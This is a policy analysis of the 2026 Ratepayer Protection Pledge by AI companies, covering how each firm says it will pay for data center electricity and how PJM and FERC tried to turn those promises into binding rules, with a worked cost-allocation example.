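In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation*, Trump declared that the companies "guarantee" that data centers will not raise household electricity costs. The companies made a weaker commitment in the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, agreeing to "protect American consumers from price hikes." The pledge's phrase about paying the full cost "no matter what" appears in a sentence about what Trump is asking of them.

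The companies' most important commitment is to "build, bring, or buy" new generation for their new demand. The plants must be "new or otherwise additive," but "additive" is undefined. A reopened reactor such as Crane surely counts. The term might also cover an old plant that would have closed without the data center's contract, or a solar farm whose yearly output matches the data center's use but which adds nothing at the winter peak. The commitment also has no deadline, so a company could open a data center in 2027 and its power plant in 2031.

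The companies also promise to pay for all the new delivery equipment their data centers require. The cost is easy to assign for a substation that serves one building, but much harder for network upgrades, which reinforce other parts of the grid and may serve many customers. The pledge includes no method for calculating a data center's share, and the word "adequate" can be interpreted in many ways.

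Under the commitment on rates, companies will negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and will pay for the power and equipment brought online for them whether they use it or not. The commitment sets no minimum contract length and requires no deposit. Virginia's regulators had settled such details in November 2025, as Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) explain in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*. Large users there must sign for at least 14 years and pay at least 85 percent of their contracted transmission and distribution costs and 60 percent of generation costs. Read literally, the pledge is stricter than Virginia's rule, since the companies would pay for everything, but unlike the pledge, Virginia's rule is enforceable.

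A commitment to hire and train local workers includes no numbers and has little to do with bills. The last commitment is to coordinate with grid operators and make backup generators available "whenever possible" when power is scarce. That could prevent a blackout, but it is too loose for PJM to count on when it buys capacity.

No one is assigned to check whether the companies keep their promises. Power Magazine found no provision for independent audits, penalties, or a method for deciding whether a company has paid enough. If a company breaks its promise, the consequences are political. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Trump that the signers were "making themselves accountable to you, Mr. President, and to the American people."

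### What each company says it will pay

Microsoft gave the plainest answer about who should pay. In *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), it rejects the argument that the public should help pay for AI's electricity because AI will benefit everyone, calling this "both unfair and politically unrealistic" when technology companies are so profitable. Microsoft said it would ask utilities and state commissions to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving it, and it supports a proposed rate in Wisconsin that would do so. On the grid that covers much of the Midwest, it has contracted for 7.9 GW of new generation, more than double what it uses there now. These promises cover data centers that Microsoft builds, owns and operates, so they may not apply to those it rents.

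Corio (2026), Google's head of data center energy, wrote in *Supporting the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge* that the company promises to pay for all the power it uses and for new infrastructure costs "directly driven by our growth." Because the promise is limited to costs "directly" driven by Google's growth, it may not cover a new line that serves Google and several towns. Google prefers contracts with guaranteed minimum payments and collateral, which it began using in 2025.

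Amazon sees much less to fix, saying that it already pays its full costs and that independent studies show data centers help keep rates down. Its best example is an agreement in Indiana that should save a utility's customers about $1 billion over 15 years. Amazon also lists its financial support for the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which it says will help keep the plant running. But Susquehanna is an existing plant in PJM, so the deal adds no supply unless the plant would otherwise have closed.

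Meta's executives mostly praised the pledge. In the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said it "ensures families aren't the ones footing the bill." CEBA, a trade group for buyers of clean energy, reports in *A Pledge for Power* that Meta says it covers the full cost of the energy its data centers use. Covering that cost is different from paying for the data centers' effect on other people's prices. Meta has also arranged to buy 6.6 GW of nuclear power, but the full amount may not arrive until 2035.

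In *Stargate Community* (2026), OpenAI promised to pay its "own way on energy," with a different plan for each site. In Wisconsin, its partners will underwrite all the investment in power infrastructure through a special rate. In Michigan, the project will use the local utility's "existing resources" and a new battery that the project pays for. OpenAI says the Michigan arrangement is meant to leave other customers' rates unchanged, and it may, but existing plants do not seem to be "new or otherwise additive."

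Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did not sign the pledge. Power Magazine reported that the company was absent from the event after a dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models. On February 11, Anthropic had published its own promise to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers and, where new generation is not yet running, to "estimate and cover demand-driven price effects." The second part goes further than the pledge, because such effects include higher capacity prices, which none of the pledge's five commitments addresses directly. The estimate will be contentious, since it depends on what prices would have been without the data centers. Anthropic is still "exploring" what to do about data centers it rents.

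### Where the companies resist

The companies have been much less enthusiastic about mandatory rules. In November 2025, the PJM Legislators Collaborative (2025), a group of state lawmakers, asked PJM to require data centers to bring their own capacity as a "safety backstop." The lawmakers were responding to a plan that offered self-supply only as an option. It came from four governors and the Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose members include Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. After the signing, the coalition, Amazon, Google and Meta sponsored their own framework for self-supply at PJM, in the Data Center Coalition's *Draft Problem / Opportunity Statement* (2026). PJM asked FERC for a compulsory version that August, according to States Newsroom's *New proposal from grid operator PJM* (2026).

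The Data Center Coalition has fought compulsory curtailment harder. In August 2025, PJM suggested requiring loads of 50 MW or more to accept curtailment before they could connect. The coalition warned that PJM risked exceeding its legal authority, Canary Media reported. It told Maryland legislators that data centers aim to run 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, and that a compulsory program would force them to run backup generators or risk cutting off hospitals and government agencies. This is not a very strong objection to curtailment in general, because backup generators are meant for emergencies and the pledge's signers have offered theirs. The coalition's better objection is that some proposals also restrict which kinds of generator may run.

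### The argument over a voluntary pledge

Boak and Daly reported that Trump said of the companies at the signing, "They need some PR help." Critics thought the pledge was mostly public relations. Lena Moffitt of Evergreen Action, an environmental group, said that ratepayers had no way to verify whether the companies kept their promises. Earthjustice wanted laws and regulations instead. Juan Londoño of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance praised the pledge for letting companies choose between building generation, paying for grid upgrades and negotiating rates. The pledge asks them to do all three, so his description makes it sound weaker than it is.

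Companies and states were already making such deals. By November 2025, state regulators had approved 36 special tariffs or service rules for large loads, and another 29 were pending or proposed, according to a database that Power Magazine cites. This makes it hard to say how much the pledge changed. Jeff Jakubiak, an energy lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thought the pledge would lead to more generation "than otherwise would have been built," because the companies want to avoid conflict with the administration, according to Semafor's *Big Tech pledges to cover AI data center power costs* (2026).

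The federal government has no power over retail rates, so the states must do most of the enforcing. At the signing, Wright pressed the FERC commissioners present for speed: "Please get us approvals." Faster approvals would help new plants and data centers connect, but they would not change how a state divides costs among customers. Klaus and MacCarthy are more hopeful than the environmental groups. They think the pledge and the new state tariffs together form a workable framework, provided that states write the details into binding rules. (Their publisher, Brookings, discloses donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.) In the later version of the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the governors who endorsed the pledge that July promised to carry it out "to the greatest extent possible."

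The hardest problem for the pledge is shared costs. Consultants for the utilities' trade group found that PJM's market rules do not allow it to charge data centers for the extra cost of serving them, Power Magazine reported. Residential rates rose 18.4 percent in Maryland and 17.5 percent in Pennsylvania in the year to October 2025, the largest increases in the country. Most utilities in those states own no power plants and pass capacity costs directly on to customers.

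Wright said the signers would help "stop the rise of electricity prices." David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, expected prices to fall as the companies paid for grid upgrades and sold their excess power. Jarrod Agen, the council's executive director, had said in September 2025 that AI's power should not come at the ratepayer's expense, but the officials' statements that the White House published after the signing include none from him.

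Wright and Sacks have a reasonable case where a utility owns its plants and can write a good contract with a large new customer. Amazon's Indiana agreement is one example, and Meta claims customers in Louisiana will save $650 million over 15 years. Neither deal involves a utility in PJM, where the market monitor attributes nearly half of the $47.2 billion cost of the last three capacity auctions to existing and planned data centers. According to Argus Media, Joseph Bowring, the monitor, said it is virtually impossible to lower consumers' prices in the near term because those auctions have already fixed prices until 2028.

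## June to December 2026: turning the promises into rules

In October 2025, months before the companies signed the pledge, Energy Secretary Wright asked FERC to write a national rule for connecting large loads. He can propose a rule but cannot make the commission adopt it. His proposal covered users of more than 20 MW that connect directly to high-voltage lines. These users would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they required. Data centers that agreed to cut their power use when required, or that brought their own power plants, could have their connection requests studied faster. Wright wanted a final decision by the end of April 2026.

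### Six orders instead of one rule

On June 18, seven weeks late, FERC issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates, including PJM, instead of adopting a national rule. Each order provisionally found the operator's tariff unjust and unreasonable because it did not deal properly with large loads. Each operator then had to defend its tariff or propose a better one. Gulstone, Forshay and colleagues (2026) explain in *FERC Advances New Oversight Framework for Large Loads and Co-Located Generation* that FERC wants quicker studies, protection against cost shifting, clearer information about transmission costs, and new kinds of service for data centers that can reduce their demand.

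FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, argued that separate orders would bring reforms sooner than a rulemaking, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026), though she did not rule out a national rule later. But the orders leave gaps in coverage, because much of the Southeast has no regional operator and most of the Texas grid is outside FERC's authority. They also apply prospectively, so a data center with an existing agreement should keep its terms, and they leave retail rates to the states. Wright nevertheless welcomed the orders. His deputy, James Danly, said in a Department of Energy statement (2026) that preventing "unjust cost shifts onto existing customers" would advance the pledge.

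Another order that day restricted one way of avoiding transmission charges in PJM. Under the old rules, a supplier could subtract all the output of a power plant at a customer's site from the customer's demand before PJM calculated the charges. A 500 MW data center with its own 500 MW plant could therefore add almost nothing to the supplier's charges, even though it would rely on the grid whenever the plant broke down. FERC accepted a limit of 50 MW per site. For the rest, the supplier must pay for full service or choose a new service under which the data center limits what it takes from the grid. A data center that twice failed to cut back when told to would lose that option.

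This is a real gain for other customers, but it will come slowly. Plants with contracts in place by December 18, 2025, keep the old treatment, according to National Law Review, and PJM proposed to start the new services only in June 2029. FERC urged PJM to consider an earlier date.

The operators had 60 days to answer the June orders and could ask for a pause of up to 90 days. They also had to report within a month on how they would secure enough power. In its July 20 report, PJM (2026) cited its planned backstop procurement, which it called a "transitional measure" while it looked for something more durable.

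Three days later, the White House added nearly 200 signers to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. But adding signers could not settle how to divide a shared cost, and the backstop in PJM was the first big test of how to do so.

### How the backstop would work

The council and the governors had asked PJM to begin the procurement by September 2026. The need grew in July, when PJM's capacity auction for the year beginning June 2028 fell 6,831 MW short. More than two-thirds of PJM's members, weighted by sector, supported a plan for buyers to sign up for new capacity voluntarily. The board doubted that volunteers would buy enough and chose a compulsory version, according to PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026).

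PJM filed that version with FERC on July 31. Under it, PJM would first help data centers find new power plants and sign private contracts with them. It would then buy the rest of the missing capacity itself, choosing the projects that could start earliest and, among those, the cheapest. Each plant would receive the price it bid, as long as the average stayed at or below $555 per megawatt per day. The contracts would all end in 2043, so a plant that opened in 2028 would get 15 years and one that opened in June 2032, the latest date allowed, would get 11.

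That last date is a weakness, because the shortfall begins in 2028. PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) sets a penalty of only 20 percent of the contract price for late plants, and PJM would cancel a contract after three years of delay. The plants won't relieve the capacity auction until they open.

The blog Electron Economics (2026) makes a different criticism, calling the plan a "sorting machine" that lets the companies with the strongest balance sheets contract privately and leaves everyone else to pay for the remainder. The criticism is fair if the private buyers take the cheapest projects. But every qualifying private contract also reduces the amount PJM has to buy, so other customers would pay a higher price for fewer megawatts.

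PJM would divide the cost among local areas according to their growth in demand, and then among the load-serving entities in each area. The local utility, following the state's instructions, could tell PJM which customers' suppliers to charge. Otherwise PJM would spread the charge over all demand in the area, so a state that did nothing would leave households paying part of it. Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, reported PJM's view that the plan depends on states protecting retail customers.

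### A worked example

Under PJM's July design, contracts with new plants reduce the target for the whole region, and PJM divides what is left according to each area's share of growth. Suppose that a utility expects 1,000 MW of new data centers and that such contracts cover 600 MW of them. PJM would charge the utility based on its area's share of the remaining regional target, rather than for the other 400 MW.

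If the region expects 10,000 MW of growth (an invented figure), the utility's share is 10 percent. With no contracts anywhere, the utility would be responsible for 683 MW of the 6,831 MW target. Contracts for 600 MW by its data centers would reduce that by only 60 MW, and the other 540 MW of the reduction would go to other utilities. This weakens the incentive to self-supply, unless the state shifts the charge toward data centers without contracts. PJM's October revision changed how growth is measured, but PJM still deducts contracts from the regional target.

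Suppose contracts across the region cut the target to 4,000 MW, leaving this utility responsible for 400 MW. At $555 per megawatt per day, the plants would receive $81 million a year. Less than half of this would be a new charge, because the plants must also sell into the ordinary capacity auction, and PJM subtracts what they earn there. EUCI's *Facing Economic, Capacity and Regulatory Pressures, PJM Offers New Policies* reports that the July auction bought 138 GW for $16.4 billion. That works out to about $325 per megawatt per day, the level of the price cap. At that price, the auction would cover $47 million, and the backstop charge would be the remaining $34 million.

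| Capacity bought | Plants receive per year | Ordinary auction covers | Extra backstop charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 MW (one utility) | $81 million | $47 million | $34 million |
| 630 MW | $128 million | $75 million | $53 million |
| 6,831 MW (full target) | $1.38 billion | $810 million | $573 million |

Households would pay none of the $34 million if the state assigns it to data centers, and about $34 a year each, or $2.80 a month, if the state spreads it over a million homes and nobody else. Businesses would normally pay part of the charge, which would lower the household figure. The charge would rise if the auction price fell. At an auction price of $100, it would be $66 a year per home, although that home would also pay much less for ordinary capacity.

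The data centers could easily afford the extra charge, which comes to about $84,000 a year per megawatt. OpenAI's original Stargate plan was to invest $500 billion for 10 GW, or $50 million per megawatt.

Collateral is a harder problem. The July plan required load-serving entities to post $1.5 million for every megawatt assigned to them. For 400 MW that is $600 million, nearly 18 times the yearly charge in the example. The collateral was meant to protect the other entities if one stopped paying, because PJM would divide the unpaid amount among them.

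### FERC's delay and the shrinking target

PJM planned to open bidding on September 30. The day before, FERC accepted the proposal but suspended it for five months. It ordered written arguments on how to divide the cost, how much collateral to require, and what a utility would owe if it left PJM. It also encouraged PJM to skip that process by filing a better plan, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* (2026).

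PJM says that FERC "largely accepted" the plan, but the trade press reported that FERC "only partially approved" it (Howland 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). PJM's description is legally defensible, since FERC did accept the filing. For ratepayers, the trade press description is better because the main question FERC left open was who pays.

On October 29, PJM filed an amended plan, described in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). PJM would take bids from March 1 to March 28, 2027, set the final target on April 28 and publish the results on May 10. The July version divided costs according to all forecast growth in demand. The amended plan counts only growth from large loads, measured from the actual summer 2026 peak, so an area would not pay more because its homes are switching to electric heating. PJM also lowered the collateral and removed an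 exemption for certain municipal and cooperative utilities.

By then the amount to buy had become uncertain. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said PJM might need as little as 630 MW, because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads. That would be a cut of more than 90 percent. In the example above, the utility's share would fall to 63 MW and the charge to 44 cents a month per home.

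The timing fits PJM's yearly calendar. Utilities submit their large-load figures each September, and PJM finalizes them in November or December, according to Mooney's *Large Load Adjustment Request Timeline* (2026). PJM also asked for more detail on the 2026 form, including about state review. Ascend Analytics had predicted in *Key Implications of PJM's Newly Released Proposal for its Backstop Procurement Process* that forecasts would become more conservative once they carried real costs.

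The drop may have come from utilities removing speculative projects that nobody was going to build, which would spare ratepayers from paying for plants they don't need. Utilities may also be reporting low numbers because a higher number means a bigger bill, in which case the data centers will arrive anyway and PJM will be short again. Both are probably happening to some extent, and the lower target saves money only to the extent that the old forecast was wrong. PJM still expects about 70 GW of new large loads by 2038.

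### The much larger bill from the ordinary auction

Even at full size, the backstop's extra charge would equal about 3.5 percent of the cost of the July auction. Most of the costs that data centers shift to other PJM customers come through the ordinary auction.

PJM's market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges to customers from the last four auctions to data centers, including $6.3 billion from July (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Energy-Storage.news' *PJM targets data centre demand with 6GW backstop auction* puts the July figure at $6.5 billion and attributes $6.2 billion of it to forecast demand from data centers that do not exist yet.

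The monitor's estimate compares the auction with a hypothetical one that has no data center demand. It is a good measure of how much that demand raised the total, but households paid only part of the increase, since businesses and data centers also pay capacity charges. The estimate also depends on the supply of power plants. About 15 GW of plants in PJM have retired since 2022, and the same data centers would have raised the price less if those plants were still running.

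There is less evidence from actual bills. Energy-Storage.news reports that customers of Pepco, the utility in Washington, D.C., paid about $10 a month more because of capacity prices in the year from June 2025. The same article cites an NRDC forecast that average households in PJM could pay roughly $70 a month more by 2028 than before prices surged.

The $70 forecast looks too high for capacity costs alone. The auction price rose from $28.92 for the year starting June 2024 to about $325 for the year starting June 2028, which adds about $9 to a household's monthly bill for every kilowatt it draws at the peak. A home drawing 3 kilowatts would pay $27 more a month. To reach $70, it would have to draw nearly 8 kilowatts, which is a lot for an average home. NRDC may have included other costs or assumed that the price cap would end. In April 2026, FERC extended the cap to the auctions covering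 the two years from June 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026).

PJM's board wanted to act more directly by leaving new large loads out of its capacity auctions unless they brought their own capacity, starting with the auction for the year beginning June 2029. "Existing consumers should not bear higher capacity costs" caused by such loads, according to the PJM letter. Data centers without their own capacity would then be among the first to cut their power use when supply ran short. Utilities would have to offer to pay them for the cuts, possibly at other customers' expense, although a state could let data centers waive the payment in line with the pledge.

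On October 9, FERC rejected the curtailment rule. It found that parts of the proposal appeared to be outside its jurisdiction and that PJM had not shown the rest to be fair, according to Troutman Energy Report. It accepted only PJM's definition of a large load and a registry to track such loads. The registry will help states see which data centers are coming, but it doesn't change electricity bills.

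PJM was then preparing to hold its next capacity auction in December. In November, state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor asked it to wait until it had taken data centers out of the forecast, saying that customers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily, as Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*. The collapse of the backstop target supports them, since it suggests that the earlier forecast was badly inflated. But data centers that do open will use electricity whether or not they are in the forecast. If PJM buys no capacity for them, it needs the authority to curtail their use, and FERC had just refused the rule that would have provided that authority.

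A DOE emergency order of September 1, summarized in the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), lets PJM direct backup generators to run as a last resort, around the point when a grid operator would start cutting off customers. This goes further than the pledge's voluntary offer of generators, but it does not reduce the capacity that PJM has to buy. DOE's emergency orders can also create costs. On October 19, FERC rejected for the second time a plan by TransAlta, which owns a coal plant in Washington State, to recover what it spent obeying a DOE order to keep the plant available.

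Outside PJM's auction, regulators can more easily keep the cost of powering data centers separate. On November 19, FERC approved contracts under which a sister company of the Indiana utility NIPSCO will supply power for large loads. NIPSCO is also the utility in Amazon's Indiana agreement. The arrangement is meant to protect NIPSCO's other customers. Because a separate company provides the data centers' power, the state can keep those costs out of household rates.
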